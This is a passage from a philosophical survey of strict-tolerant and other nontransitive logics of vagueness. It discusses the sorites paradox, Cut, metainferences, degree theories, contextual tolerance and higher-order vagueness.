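In the three-valued version of ST, a position can be acceptable even if adding either the assertion or the denial of some sentence would make it unacceptable. Suppose that *a* is similar in height to *b*, and *b* to *c*, and that Carla grants this, asserts that *a* is tall and denies that *c* is tall. If she also asserts that *b* is tall, she violates the tolerance step from *b* to *c*. If she denies it, she violates the step from *a* to *b*. She therefore can't give a strict verdict on *b*, although nothing she has said so far is wrong.

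Ripley's main example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". His rules for "true" put both asserting and denying this sentence out of bounds. Cut would then put even the empty position, in which nothing is asserted or denied, out of bounds. Ripley blames Cut. Others would blame his rule that "A" and "'A' is true" always mean the same, just as most philosophers of vagueness would blame tolerance.

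Restall has argued that Cut is part of the nature of assertion and denial. To deny something, he says, is to place it out of further consideration. If a person's other commitments already rule out asserting A, then A is in effect out of consideration, so denying it must at least be coherent. Ripley answers that a denial can rule out more than the corresponding assertion. Denying that Melbourne is bigger than Darwin also rules out asserting the two comparisons with Brisbane together. Similarly, if Carla denied that *b* is tall, she would also conflict with her assertion about *a*. Woods (2016), in *Assertion, denial, content, and (logical) form*, raises a different difficulty for Restall. He thinks Restall needs at least a notion of logical form to avoid counterexamples to Cut.

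Ripley's reply shows that Cut does not follow from the meaning of "deny" alone, but it does not show that Cut is false. Someone who accepts Cut can agree with everything he says about Melbourne and still conclude from Carla's predicament that one of the two tolerance steps was never binding. Ripley later describes the bounds as a social kind, which people create and sustain through their practices, so the disagreement is partly about how people in fact treat each other's assertions. They would probably object if Carla called *a* tall and flatly denied that a neighbour who looked the same height was tall. It is less clear whether they would also require her to give a verdict on everybody.

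Carla can still speak about *b*. So far, "assertion" and "denial" have meant their strict forms, and Ripley defines tolerant forms from them. A tolerant assertion is in bounds exactly when a strict denial is out of bounds, and a tolerant denial is in bounds exactly when a strict assertion is out of bounds. Carla may therefore tolerantly assert that *b* is tall and may also tolerantly deny it. A valid argument can now guide what she says as well as what she avoids, because if she strictly asserts the premises and takes a stand on the conclusion, she must at least tolerantly assert it.

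A sentence that can be neither strictly asserted nor strictly denied can be both tolerantly asserted and tolerantly denied. In *Tolerance and the Bounds*, French (2021) uses this connection to relate nontransitive logics to logics in which A need not follow from A. He suggests that both kinds of logic reflect the same facts about how strict and tolerant acts constrain each other.

With two kinds of assertion, people must keep track of how strongly they have asserted each sentence. Cobreros and colleagues (2015) compare this to a precaution that classical logicians already take. If "Aristotle" refers to the philosopher in one premise and to a shipping magnate in another, even *modus ponens* can lead from truth to falsehood. Logicians normally assume that someone has removed such ambiguities in advance. People using ST must watch for changes in the force of an assertion as well as changes in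 its content. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because settling which Aristotle is meant restores free chaining, while settling that "*b* is tall" is only tolerantly assertible shows people that they can't chain freely.

### Zardini on following from

The same question about what acceptance commits people to arises for Zardini's logics, and he devotes a chapter of his thesis to it. He also considers reasons other than tolerance for thinking that consequence may be nontransitive. Some logicians require premises to be relevant to their conclusion. "It is raining or the moon is made of cheese" follows from "it is raining", and together with "it is not raining" it entails that the moon is made of cheese. The premises of each step may seem relevant to its conclusion, but the two steps together lead from a contradiction about the weather to a claim about the moon. Probable inferences cannot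 always be chained either. If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is certainly a bird, and if Tweety is a bird, Tweety probably flies, but penguins do not fly.

He considers two objections to the idea of nontransitive consequence. One concerns the link between consequence and inference. Someone who validly infers B from A now accepts B, and people reason from what they accept. If C follows from B, it seems arbitrary to tell them not to infer C.

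Zardini's principle that only unstretched truth may be stretched suggests that what a person may infer from B depends on how they came to accept it. Suppose two clerks both accept that person 2 in the row is tall. One has looked at person 2, while the other has looked only at person 1 and inferred that person 2 is tall because the two are similar in height. The first clerk may go on to infer that person 3 is tall, but the second may not.

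The distinction is reasonable, but it requires people to remember their grounds, which they often forget. Zardini counts memory among the safe sources of starting information. Suppose the clerk who inferred that person 2 is tall merely remembers it the next day. If that made it a new starting point, the clerk could infer, one person a day, that everyone in the row is tall. A defender should say that a remembered belief keeps the standing it had before.

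The other objection is that consequence must be transitive because valid arguments preserve truth. If B is true whenever A is, and C is true whenever B is, then C must be true whenever A is. But this reasoning itself chains two conditionals about truth. Anyone who doubts that conditionals about vague matters can always be chained has the same reason to doubt it when those conditionals contain the word "true", so the objection is partly circular.

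That reply is consistent, but it does not remove the difficulty entirely. The models of Zardini's logics specify precisely which values are good enough for premises and which are good enough for conclusions. A tolerance step can lead from premises with the higher status to a conclusion with only the lower one, and *modus ponens* can lead from premises with only the lower status to a conclusion with neither. Validity therefore preserves neither status. Zardini can still maintain that valid arguments preserve truth, because he reads the values as levels of goodness rather than as truth, but then the models do not explain why valid arguments preserve truth.

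Ripley adds a validity predicate to his ST system and proves that valid arguments preserve truth, meaning that if the argument from A to B is valid and A is true, then B is true. Most rival theories of truth cannot accept this theorem without paradox. Chaining still fails in ST because the theorem, like the tolerance principle, cannot always be used as a premise just because it has been proved.

Zardini also attributes an asymmetry between premises and conclusions to nontransitive consequence. The degree theorist Nicholas Smith compares this asymmetry to building codes, which require foundations to bear more weight than the storeys above them. Similarly, a sentence must meet a higher standard if further inferences will rest on it. This asymmetry does not by itself make a logic nontransitive. Smith requires premises to be more than half true and conclusions to be at least half true, but the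 resulting logic is classical and transitive. Chains of inference break only when something else, such as a rule for similarity, lets a step lead from a sentence that meets the premise standard to one that meets only the conclusion standard.

Nontransitive consequence is also local, as Zardini puts it. In a transitive logic, people can add a theory's consequences to the theory without changing what follows from it, so they need not distinguish what they started with from what they have derived. In a nontransitive logic, adding a consequence can produce new consequences, as it would if the second clerk wrote "person 2 is tall" on the list of things he had observed. People therefore have to go back to the original premises each time they want to know what follows from them.

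### Is strict-tolerant logic classical?

Supporters of ST say it keeps classical logic while adding tolerance. The valid arguments that do not mention similarity are exactly the classical ones, but opinions differ about whether this makes ST classical. In *The Logics of Strict-Tolerant Logic*, Barrio, Rosenblatt and Tajer (2015) argue that ST, properly understood, is weaker than classical logic. Their case rests on metainferences such as Cut.

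A metainference leads from some arguments to a further argument, and logicians judge it in two ways. On the global test, the further argument must be valid whenever the starting arguments are. On the local test, any model that is a counterexample to the further argument must also be a counterexample to at least one of the starting arguments. For arguments that don't mention similarity, Cut passes the global test in ST, because the valid arguments are the classical ones. But it fails the local test. If A, B and C have the values 1, 1/2 and 0, the model is a counterexample to the argument from A to C, but not to the argument from A to B or the argument from B to C.

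The local test matters even if we only want to join valid arguments, because a metainference that passes it still preserves validity however we restrict the models. Without similarity, Cut passes only the global test. It fails that test too once we require that similar things never have the values 1 and 0, which is the restriction that makes tolerance valid. For a logic of vagueness, then, the critics are right to care about the local test. Paoli and Přenosil report that many specialists consider it the most appropriate one, although the debate is still lively.

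By this test, the metainferences of ST correspond to the inferences of LP. Replace each argument with the conditional from its premises to its conclusion. The conditional is at least tolerantly true in exactly those models that are not counterexamples to the argument. A metainference is therefore locally valid when the tolerant truth of some conditionals guarantees the tolerant truth of another, and LP is the logic that preserves tolerant truth. Cut becomes the inference from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to "if A, then C". With the values above, the first two conditionals have the value 1/2 and the last has the value 0, so the inference is invalid in LP. Barrio, Rosenblatt and Tajer drew this connection for versions of both logics with a truth predicate, and Bogdan Dicher and Paoli developed it further. The connection raises the suspicion that ST solves the paradoxes in the same way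 as LP, but at the level of metainferences instead of inferences.

Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2020), in *Inferences and Metainferences in ST*, reply that the same kind of reasoning connects ST just as closely with K3. The link with LP is easiest to see if we consider which sentences follow from no premises. We can instead consider which sentences are refuted, meaning that the argument from them to an empty conclusion is valid. In a given model, A counts as refuted if it is not strictly true. A metainference from the refutation of B to the refutation of A then works exactly when strict truth passes from A to B, and K3 is the logic that preserves strict truth. ST treats the two directions symmetrically, so it is no more a disguised version of LP than of K3. The reply succeeds on that point, but Cobreros and colleagues grant the more important charge, that ST is not classical in every respect.

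Ripley had already called ST "weakly" classical. He thinks the complaint that it is not fully classical repeats the complaint that it is not transitive, since Cut is the only rule missing. His calculus does lack only Cut, but that does not settle whether a logic that loses Cut is still the same logic.

Barrio, Pailos and Szmuc's *A Hierarchy of Classical and Paraconsistent Logics* shows that the loss can be moved to a higher level. The two standards of ST can be applied to whole arguments as well as to sentences. A model strictly satisfies the argument from A to B if A has the value 0 or B has the value 1, and tolerantly satisfies it if A is below 1 or B is above 0. A metainference is then valid if every model that strictly satisfies its premise arguments tolerantly satisfies its conclusion. Cut is valid by this definition. If a model strictly satisfies the arguments from A to B and from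 B to C, then either A is 0 or B is 1, and if B is 1, C must also be 1. So A is 0 or C is 1, which means that the model strictly, and therefore tolerantly, satisfies the argument from A to C.

Repeating the construction gives a hierarchy of logics that become progressively more classical. Scambler (2019), in *Classical Logic and the Strict Tolerant Hierarchy*, describes the result that for every level there is a logic that agrees with classical logic up to that level. Each of these logics still disagrees with classical logic at some higher level, about inferences between metainferences, or inferences between those. Barrio, Pailos and Szmuc conclude that we should identify a logic by the inferences it validates at all levels, and by that criterion none of the systems in their hierarchy is entirely classical.

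Restoring Cut in this way does not bring back the sorites. A tolerance step from a case with the value 1 to a case with the value 1/2 is only tolerantly satisfied, since its premise is not 0 and its conclusion is not 1. The revised Cut starts only from strictly satisfied arguments, so it cannot join such steps. The higher logics are formally closer to classical logic, but they do not let anyone reason further along the row.

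*Effects of the Strict-Tolerant Approach on Intuitionistic and Minimal Logic* (Barroso-Nascimento and Mejia 2025) extends the same methods to two systems weaker than classical logic, neither of which assumes that every sentence or its negation holds. Paoli and Přenosil call ST's claim to preserve classical logic controversial and decline to take sides. More theorems are unlikely to end the dispute, since both camps accept the existing ones and disagree about how much of a logic consists of its valid arguments.

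## Other ways to limit repeated use of tolerance

Giving up Cut is one way to keep tolerance from being applied repeatedly along a whole sorites series. Other logicians let people withdraw a conclusion when contrary information arrives, count how often the tolerance principle is used, let the degree of truth decline gradually from case to case, or restrict tolerance to groups of cases that do not contain a whole series. These proposals stop the reasoning at different points and for different reasons.

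### Conclusions that new information can cancel

A logic is monotonic if adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. Classical logic and ST are both monotonic, but much everyday reasoning is not. For example, a traveller who finds no direct flight in a timetable concludes that there is none, but drops that conclusion on learning of one. In *Tolerant reasoning*, Cobreros and colleagues explore the idea that tolerance works in the same way. In ST, people can rely on tolerance for only a step or two, whatever else they know. A nonmonotonic logic can let them keep applying it until something they know rules out the next step.

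Hu and Misiuna had already proposed nonmonotonic treatments of the sorites, but both relied on a special "if". Hu conceded that his account did not deal with the version of the paradox that uses "not" and "and" instead of "if". Cobreros and colleagues keep the ordinary conditional and change the definition of validity.

They start from the strongest meaning hypothesis, on which hearers read a sentence as strictly as they can. They make this precise using truth-makers, the facts that would make a sentence true. The only truth-maker of "case 5 is P" is the fact that case 5 is P. A sentence with "or" has the truth-makers of both its halves, while each truth-maker of a sentence with "and" combines one truth-maker from each half. For each simple fact, a possible situation contains that fact, its opposite, or both. If it contains both, the corresponding sentence has the value 1/2. The pragmatic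 reading of a sentence covers the situations that contain one of its truth-makers and as few opposites of the facts in that truth-maker as possible. On this reading, "case 5 is P" means that case 5 is strictly P, while "case 5 is P and not P" means that it is borderline.

This gives two new kinds of validity, both of which apply the pragmatic reading to the conjunction of the premises. An argument is pragmatic-to-tolerant valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true in every situation that this reading covers. It is pragmatic-to-pragmatic valid if the pragmatic reading of the conclusion also covers all of those situations.

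Similarity now comes in degrees too. The statement that *a* is similar to *b* has the value 1 minus the difference between their values for P. It is strictly true if the two values are equal, and only tolerantly true if one is 1 and the other is 1/2. Cobreros and colleagues admit that it is odd for this to make a person 2 metres tall and one 3 metres tall fully similar with respect to "tall".

In the row of ten, the premises are that case 1 is P and that each case is similar to the next. These premises can all be strictly true together, so they are strictly true on the pragmatic reading. Case 1 then has the value 1 and each case has the same value as the next, so case 10 also has the value 1. "Case 10 is P" therefore follows on both relations. Similarly, in the row of 501 people, a clerk who knew only that person 1 is tall and that neighbours are similar could conclude that person 501 is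 tall.

If we add the premise that case 10 is not P, the eleven premises can't all be strictly true, so the pragmatic reading requires relaxing some of them to the value 1/2. Relaxing two is always enough. If the two are the similarity of cases 4 and 5 and that of cases 6 and 7, then cases 1 to 4 have the value 1, cases 5 and 6 have 1/2, and cases 7 to 10 have 0. "Case 10 is P" has the value 0 here, so it no longer follows on either relation.

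The definitions cancel more conclusions than this. Relaxing any two of the eleven premises is enough, including "case 1 is P" and the similarity of cases 1 and 2. If we relax those two, case 1 has the value 1/2 and all the others have 0, so even "case 2 is P" no longer follows. On the pragmatic-to-pragmatic relation, the premise "case 1 is P" does not follow either. In ST, however, "case 2 is P" still follows after we add the premise that case 10 is not P. A rule that kept the verdicts on the two end cases fixed would restore the inference to "case 2 is P" on the pragmatic-to-tolerant relation, but the definitions contain no such rule.

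The pragmatic-to-pragmatic relation is transitive, unlike the pragmatic-to-tolerant relation. A relation is transitive in this sense if, whenever B follows from some premises and C follows from those premises together with B, C also follows from the original premises alone. The pragmatic-to-pragmatic relation is transitive because premises and conclusions meet the same kind of standard, so adding B as a premise does not change what the premises mean. An example by Shawn Standefer shows that transitivity fails for the pragmatic-to-tolerant relation. Suppose the premises are that *a* is P and that *a* is not P. Then *a* has the value 1/2, which is never more than 1/2 away from the value of *b*, so it follows tolerantly that *a* is similar to *b*. If we add this similarity as a premise, the pragmatic reading makes it strictly true, so *b* also gets the value 1/2 and "*b* is P" follows. Without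 the added premise, *b* may have the value 0, so "*b* is P" does not follow.

Both relations remove the double diagnosis that Cobreros and colleagues regard as a limitation of ST. The long argument is valid whether or not the tolerance principle is among its premises, and both forms become invalid if we add the premise that the last case is not P. But neither relation preserves classical logic, since a contradiction no longer entails everything. On the pragmatic-to-pragmatic relation, "*a* is P and not P" does not even entail "*a* is P", which fits the experiments in which people accepted "tall and not tall" of a man while rejecting each half. The tolerance principle is also no longer a logical truth on this relation, because on a strict reading it fails in some situations, such as one in which everything is borderline.

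These losses are more serious the more often people reason along a series without knowing where it ends. In the philosophers' examples, everyone knows that the last case is not P, so the contrary information is always available. Someone who lacks this information gets no warning, whereas in ST the limit applies even to them.

### Rationing the tolerance premise

Classical logic lets an argument use a premise any number of times. This is due to the rule of contraction, under which a conclusion that follows from premises listing A twice also follows when they list A once. Noncontractive logics drop this rule, so an argument may be valid with three copies of a premise but invalid with two.

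John Slaney has applied this idea to the sorites. As Cobreros and colleagues present his approach, people may not freely reuse the tolerance principle as a premise. Getting from case 1 to case 10 takes nine applications of the principle, so a person who has only three copies gets as far as case 4. Like ST, this approach lets people rely on something without worry only a limited number of times, but it restricts the use of a single premise rather than the combining of arguments.

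The approach depends on stating tolerance as a premise, but ST also has tolerance as a rule that needs no such premise. If we add this rule to a noncontractive logic that keeps Cut, the argument to case 10 uses "case 1 is P" and each of the nine similarity statements only once. Each intermediate result, such as "case 2 is P", is derived once and used once as a premise. The argument repeats only the tolerance rule, so a limit on repeated premises does not block it.

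Someone who takes this approach must also explain what it means for a principle to hold three times but not nine. Cobreros and colleagues leave this open, but they point out that some logics with degrees of truth are noncontractive when viewed in a certain way, and degrees offer an explanation.

### Letting truth run down

Suppose that "is P" is completely true of case 1, true to degree 0.9 of case 2, and so on in steps of 0.1 down to case 10, of which it is true to degree 0.1. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, the value of "if A, then B" is

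min(1, 1 − A + B),

where A and B stand for the values of the two halves. The conditional is completely true if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise loses exactly as much as B falls below A. All nine conditionals from one case to the next therefore have the value 0.9.

In longer rows, the conditionals are even closer to completely true. *A Logical Investigation of Context Dependency* (Zohar 2013) shows that if the values fall evenly from 1 to 0 in *n* steps, every tolerance conditional is true to at least degree 1 − 1/*n*. For the 500 steps in the row of people, that is 0.998. Degree theorists call tolerance almost true in this sense.

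What becomes of the sorites argument depends on the definition of validity:

- If valid arguments must preserve complete truth, *modus ponens* is valid, because B must have the value 1 if A and "if A, then B" do. The long argument is then valid as well, but it is unsound because its conditionals only have the value 0.9.
- If valid arguments must lead from premises of at least 0.9 to a conclusion of at least 0.9, all nine conditionals are good enough, but *modus ponens* fails. "Case 2 is P" and "if case 2 is P, then case 3 is P" both have the value 0.9, while "case 3 is P" has only 0.8.
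- If the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise, as Kenton Machina proposed, *modus ponens* fails at the same place.

Dorothy Edgington defines validity using the shortfall of a sentence, the amount by which it falls below complete truth. An argument is valid if the shortfall of its conclusion is never greater than the sum of the shortfalls of its premises. *Modus ponens* is valid by this definition with Łukasiewicz's conditional. For example, "case 2 is P" and the conditional to case 3 each have a shortfall of 0.1, so the shortfall of "case 3 is P" can be at most 0.2, which is its actual value.

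Every step is valid, and any number of steps can be combined, but each one weakens the guarantee. The nine conditionals have a total shortfall of 0.9, so the long argument guarantees only that "case 10 is P" is true to at least degree 0.1.

Adding shortfalls also explains why one might ration premises. A premise with a shortfall of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total each time an argument uses it, so using it twice differs from using it once. Cobreros and colleagues note that Edgington's definition of validity gives a noncontractive logic when combined with Łukasiewicz's rules. She does not use those rules, and her system agrees with classical logic, so the numbers above illustrate her definition of validity but not her whole theory.

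Smith comes closest to ST. He requires premises to be more than 0.5 true and conclusions to be at least 0.5 true. He treats "if A, then B" as "not A or B", so the values of the first four conditionals in the row of ten fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the next two (from case 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7) are 0.5, and the last three rise from 0.6 to 0.8. People may assert a conditional with the value 0.5, but they may not draw inferences from it. The long argument with the conditionals as premises is therefore valid but unsound, as in ST.

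In *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, Cobreros and colleagues add a rule for similarity that Smith's logic lacks. They require that if "*a* is P" is more than 0.5 true and "*b* is P" is less than 0.5 true, then "*a* is similar to *b*" is less than 0.5 true. Case 5 (0.6) can be fully similar to case 6 (0.5), and case 6 to case 7 (0.4), but cases 5 and 7 cannot be similar. The steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are both valid, but chaining them is not. The resulting logic has exactly the same valid arguments as the three-valued version of ST.

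This is not a peculiarity of the number 0.5. Cobreros and colleagues prove that many other thresholds give the same logic, provided that they satisfy three conditions:

- Some value is too low for a premise but not so low that it fails as a conclusion.
- A value is high enough for a premise exactly when its mirror image, 1 minus that value, fails as a conclusion. Without this, the rules for "not" and "if" break down. Suppose that premises must have the value 1 and conclusions fail only below 0.5. A tolerance step is still valid, but the matching conditional can have the value 0.4, when its first half is 0.6 true and its second half 0.4 true.
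- A claim about everything fails as a conclusion only if one of its instances does, and a claim about something is good enough for a premise only if one of its instances is. This matters when there are infinitely many values, because a series of values can get closer and closer to a threshold without reaching it.

Smith defends 0.5 as the lowest reasonable standard and says that any higher one would need further justification. Cobreros and colleagues reply that they see no advantage in a low number as such. A stronger reason to choose a wider middle band is that a row may skip the value 0.5. If one case has the value 0.55 and the next has 0.45, Smith's thresholds prevent the two neighbours from being fully similar. If premises need more than 0.7 and conclusions fail only below 0.3, both cases fall in the middle band and can be fully similar.

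Cobreros and colleagues use the equivalence to argue that three truth values are enough for what Smith wants. The values 1, 1/2 and 0 make the same arguments valid as a continuum does. Three values can also keep neighbours close in truth, if the middle value marks an overlap. Smith rejects three values, but Cobreros and colleagues report that he is willing to accept a large finite number.

The formal part of this argument is a proof, and the philosophical part depends on how we read the middle value. But the argument covers only these two purposes. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge that more values may be needed to explain comparisons such as "taller than", words such as "very", or how close something is to a clear case. Edgington's definition also uses information that three values leave out. With three values, two tolerance steps can lead from 1 to 0, so the guarantee is lost all at once.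 With shortfalls, two steps in the row of ten still guarantee a value of at least 0.8, which is much closer to how people treat a short chain.

### Keeping the whole series out of view

Haim Gaifman keeps two truth values and limits tolerance to certain contexts. In his logic, a context is a finite set of things under consideration, and whether something is P can depend on what else is in the set. The operator [C] in front of a sentence means that the sentence holds in context C.

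A context is feasible if someone can divide its members into those that are P and those that are not without separating two similar things. In the row of ten, the context of only cases 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 is feasible, since the line can go in the gap between 3 and 8. The context of all ten is not feasible, because case 1 must be P, case 10 must not be, and there is no gap between them. Gaifman's tolerance principle applies to two similar things only if both belong to a feasible context.

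Zohar constructs a model to prove that this restricted principle is consistent with the other sorites premises. If a context has a gap, everything before the first gap is P. If there is no gap and case 10 is absent, everything is P. If there is no gap and case 10 is present, only case 1 is P, and only if it belongs to the context. So case 5 is P when someone considers cases 1 to 9 but not when they consider cases 2 to 10. Tolerance holds throughout both groups and fails only between cases 1 and 2 when all ten cases are considered together. The model does not match exactly how people use "tall", but it only has to show that the premises are consistent.

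Zohar proves that the theory is inconsistent without the requirement that both things belong to the context. In Gaifman's logic, applying P to something automatically brings that thing into the context. Suppose the stated context contains only case 1. "Case 5 is P" then concerns the context of cases 1 and 5, while "case 6 is P" concerns the context of cases 1 and 6. Neither context contains a whole series, so without the requirement we could use tolerance to pass from the first claim to the second. Repeating this step would lead to the false conclusion that case 10 is P in the context of cases 1 and 10. People must therefore hold the context fixed while they compare two neighbours, as well as keeping each context small.

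Zohar also formalizes a simpler proposal by Richmond Thomason that doesn't use feasible contexts. Tolerance applies to two neighbours only in the context that contains just those two. From "case 1 is P" we can then infer that case 2 is P in the context of cases 1 and 2. The next step requires the premise that case 2 is P in the context of cases 2 and 3, which we have not established. The chain therefore breaks after one step, as it does in the three-valued version of ST. ST breaks it by giving premises and conclusions different standards, whereas in Thomason's proposal the conclusion of one step and the premise of the next are different sentences, so *modus ponens* and Cut both survive.

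Zohar found two problems in Gaifman's system. Its rules of proof did not match its models, which Zohar corrected by adding an axiom. The formula for "this context is feasible" also contained a mistake, which Gaifman confirmed. The corrected formula runs through every possible order of the things in the context. Ten things have 3,628,800 orders, so Zohar accepts that nobody could use the formula as a practical test. This hardly matters for a word like "tall", because someone can line people up by height and look for a gap.

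A harder problem is Gaifman's claim that infeasible contexts do not arise in practice. People rarely consider a complete sorites series, but someone who has to sort all 501 people in the row into two groups does. Tolerance then does not apply, even to two neighbours who look the same height, and the logic provides no guidance about them. Zohar himself does not yet find the contextual solution satisfactory. The solution's great advantage is that it keeps classical reasoning intact within any one context, so people have to watch for changes of context but not for changes in the standard of truth.

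### The approaches compared

The table places these approaches beside ST. Smith's entry describes his own logic, without the similarity rule that turns it into ST.

| Approach | What it limits | What triggers the limit | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | joining tolerance steps | a step needs a premise that is only tolerantly true | Cut; free use of logical truths as premises |
| Pragmatic-to-tolerant | conclusions drawn by tolerance | a premise that conflicts with the chain, such as "the last case is not P" | monotonicity; Cut; the law that anything follows from a contradiction |
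| Pragmatic-to-pragmatic | conclusions drawn by tolerance | the same kind of premise | monotonicity; tolerance as a logical truth; the general inference from "A and B" to A |
| Noncontractive logic | the number of times a person may use the tolerance premise | the available copies run out | contraction; tolerance as a built-in rule |
| Łukasiewicz, preserving complete truth | the conclusions that tolerance can establish | the conditionals are less than completely true | the complete truth of tolerance |
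| Łukasiewicz, preserving a degree of at least 0.9 | *modus ponens* | the conclusion falls below 0.9 | *modus ponens* |
| Edgington | the strength of the guarantee | each imperfect premise adds its shortfall | the assurance that a long argument with nearly true premises has a nearly true conclusion |
| Smith | drawing inferences from tolerance conditionals | a conditional is no more than 0.5 true | tolerance as a premise about a whole series |
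| Gaifman | the contexts in which tolerance applies | the context contains a whole sorites series | tolerance in those contexts; verdicts that hold in every context |

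## Whether a sharp line returns

The models of strict-tolerant logic (ST) contain two sharp lines, although ST does not rely on a line between the tall and the not tall. In the row of 501 people, person 180 is the last who is strictly tall and person 220 is the last who is tolerantly tall. Anyone who finds it incredible that a millimetre separates the tall from the not tall may find it just as incredible that a millimetre separates the strictly tall from the borderline.

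A similar worry concerns speakers. Suppose someone must go along the row in order and say whether each person is tall. If she starts with "yes" and does not say "yes" for everyone, she must change her answer at some particular person.

### Sharp similarity

The sharp lines in the theory come partly from the similarity relation. Persons 1 and 21 differ by exactly 2 cm, so they count as similar, while persons 1 and 22 differ by 2.1 cm and do not. But "too close to matter" seems as tolerant as "tall". If a difference is too small to matter, so is one a thousandth of a millimetre larger, and repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a difference of 50 cm is too small to matter. As it stands, ST has no answer to this sorites, because it gives "similar" no borderline cases at which the chain could break.

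Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge that sharp similarity relations may seem out of place in an account of vague words, but reply that their theory mainly needs similarity to be nontransitive, which is enough for the ordinary sorites about "tall". They could give "similar" its own similarity relation, with strict and tolerant readings, but they leave that for other work. Because they leave similarity sharp, it is always definite who is borderline. They therefore say that they account "only for first-order vagueness", meaning the vagueness of "tall" itself. They do not explain higher-order vagueness, the apparent lack of a sharp boundary around the borderline cases.

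Every model of the row has a last strictly tall person. A supporter of ST might point out that valid arguments must hold in every model, so the logic does not place the lines at persons 180 and 220 in particular. Supervaluationists say much the same about the last tall person, and a line whose position varies does not satisfy people who want no line at all.

### A sorites for "determinately tall"

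The basic language of ST has no word for "strictly", so the lines appear only in the theory that logicians use to describe the models. Bruni and Rossi (2023), in *Truth Meets Vagueness. Unifying the Semantic and the Soritical Paradoxes*, add such a word to the language. In their three-valued models, "determinately A" has the value 1 if A has the value 1, and the value 0 otherwise. They then build a new sorites:

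- Case 1 is determinately P.
- Each case is similar to the next with respect to being determinately P.
- If *x* is determinately P and *y* is similar to *x* in that respect, then *y* is determinately P.
- Therefore, case 10 is determinately P.

In the row of ten, "case 4 is P" has the value 1 and "case 5 is P" has the value 1/2. "Case 4 is determinately P" therefore has the value 1 and "case 5 is determinately P" has the value 0, so the conditional from the first to the second has the value 0. In the ordinary sorites, no tolerance conditional has the value 0. Sentences with "determinately" never have the value 1/2, which in the ordinary sorites allows each step to be valid without the whole chain being valid. A supporter of ST must therefore say that tolerance fails at one exact place for "determinately P", as classical logicians say it does for "P". Bruni and Rossi prove that K3, LP and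 tolerant-to-strict logic also cannot have both this operator and tolerance for every vague predicate.

Bruni and Rossi consider the objection that cases 4 and 5 are not similar with respect to being determinately P, since "determinately" is meant to distinguish them. They answer that "determinately tall" is still a vague and tolerant expression of English. If its intended meaning in the theory were enough reason to deny tolerance, a classical logician could deny tolerance for "tall" on the same grounds. They think one should accept tolerance for every predicate that seems tolerant, or for none.

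This demand for consistency is fair, but a supporter of ST can also use it to reply. If "determinately tall" is vague in English, an operator whose sentences only have the values 1 and 0 does not capture its meaning, so she can reject the operator. But she cannot easily manage without any such word, because people ask whether someone is clearly tall, and Cobreros and colleagues themselves use the difference between strict and tolerant assertion to explain their logic.

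The same difficulty also arises in three-valued theories of truth, where the liar sentence can have the value 1/2. With the new operator, we can write "This sentence is not determinately true", which can't have any of the three values. If it had the value 1, it would be determinately true, so it would have the value 0. If it had the value 1/2 or 0, it would not be determinately true, so it would have the value 1. Bruni and Rossi trace both problems to a mismatch between a nonclassical logic and the classical theory that describes it. A distinction that is sharp in the classical theory brings the paradox back once people can express it in the language itself.

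### Zardini's higher-order paradox

Could a vaguer word for "definitely" avoid the problem? In a chapter of his thesis written before ST existed, Zardini argues that theories that explain vagueness by borderline cases face a sorites even then. He assumes only that whatever is definitely so is so, and that whatever follows from definite truths is itself definite. His argument has two kinds of premise:

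- **Clear ends.** The first case in the row is definitely P, definitely definitely P, and so on, however often one repeats the word. The last case is definitely not P in the same unlimited way.
- **No jumps.** No case that is definitely P stands next to a case that is definitely not P. Likewise, no case that is definitely definitely P stands next to a case that is definitely not definitely P, and so on at every level. These claims are themselves definite.

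At the lowest level, "no jumps" follows from the existence of borderline cases. If a definitely tall person stood next to a definitely not tall one, everybody on one side would be definitely tall and everybody on the other definitely not, so there would be no borderline cases. Zardini extends the principle to higher levels because people are no better at finding the edge of "definitely bald" than the edge of "bald", and they seem to fail for the same reason in both cases.

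He supports "clear ends" with a thought experiment. Someone walks along a row of men, starting from a man with no hair, until she hesitates to call a man either "bald" or "not bald". She did not hesitate about the first man, so he is not a borderline case, and since he is bald, he is definitely bald. She can then walk the row again, asking who is definitely bald. She again hesitates only later in the row, so the first man is definitely definitely bald, and she can keep repeating this.

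Together, the premises are inconsistent. In the row of ten, the reasoning runs backwards from the last case:

1. Case 10 is definitely not P, so it is definitely not definitely P.
2. If case 9 were definitely definitely P, there would be a jump between cases 9 and 10. So case 9 is not definitely definitely P. Since this follows from definite premises, it is definite too.
3. By "no jumps" one level higher, case 8 is not definitely definitely definitely P.
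4. Seven more steps of the same kind lead to case 1, which is not P with ten "definitely"s in front, contrary to "clear ends".

Zardini's row goes from 0 to 1,000,000 hairs, so he needs 1,000,001 "definitely"s, but a finite number is enough for a row of any fixed length. The argument can also be adapted to some weaker logics. Step 2 refutes the supposition that case 9 is definitely definitely P by deriving an absurdity from it, and this form of argument is not valid in K3. Zardini gives another version that uses a weaker rule, valid in K3, on which a supposition that leads to absurdity is at least not definitely true. This version needs about three times as many "definitely"s.

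ST is not exactly Zardini's target, because Cobreros and colleagues explain vagueness by tolerance rather than by borderline cases. But every sorites series in ST contains borderline cases, so a supporter of ST must still say where the argument goes wrong. With Bruni and Rossi's operator, "clear ends" is true and "no jumps" is false, because case 4 is definitely definitely P and the next case, case 5, is definitely not definitely P.

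The definition of strict truth in the 2012 paper suggests a different operator. We can call a case definitely P if everything similar to it is P, and apply the definition again to get "definitely definitely P". In the row of ten, the cases drop out one at a time:

| Number of "definitely"s before "P" | Cases to which the description applies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1–5 |
| 1 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–2 |
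| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | none |

Now "no jumps" is true at every level, because whatever is definitely true of one case is true of its neighbour. But "clear ends" is false, since no case is P with five "definitely"s. In the row of 501 people, person 1, who is two metres tall, is tall with nine "definitely"s but not with ten. Zardini notes that Williamson is unusual in rejecting "clear ends". Anyone who rejects it must explain what goes wrong in the thought experiment about the bald man, where the walker has no more reason to hesitate on the tenth walk than on the first. This explanation is needed even though the loss may seem minor, since few people have opinions about ten "definitely"s.

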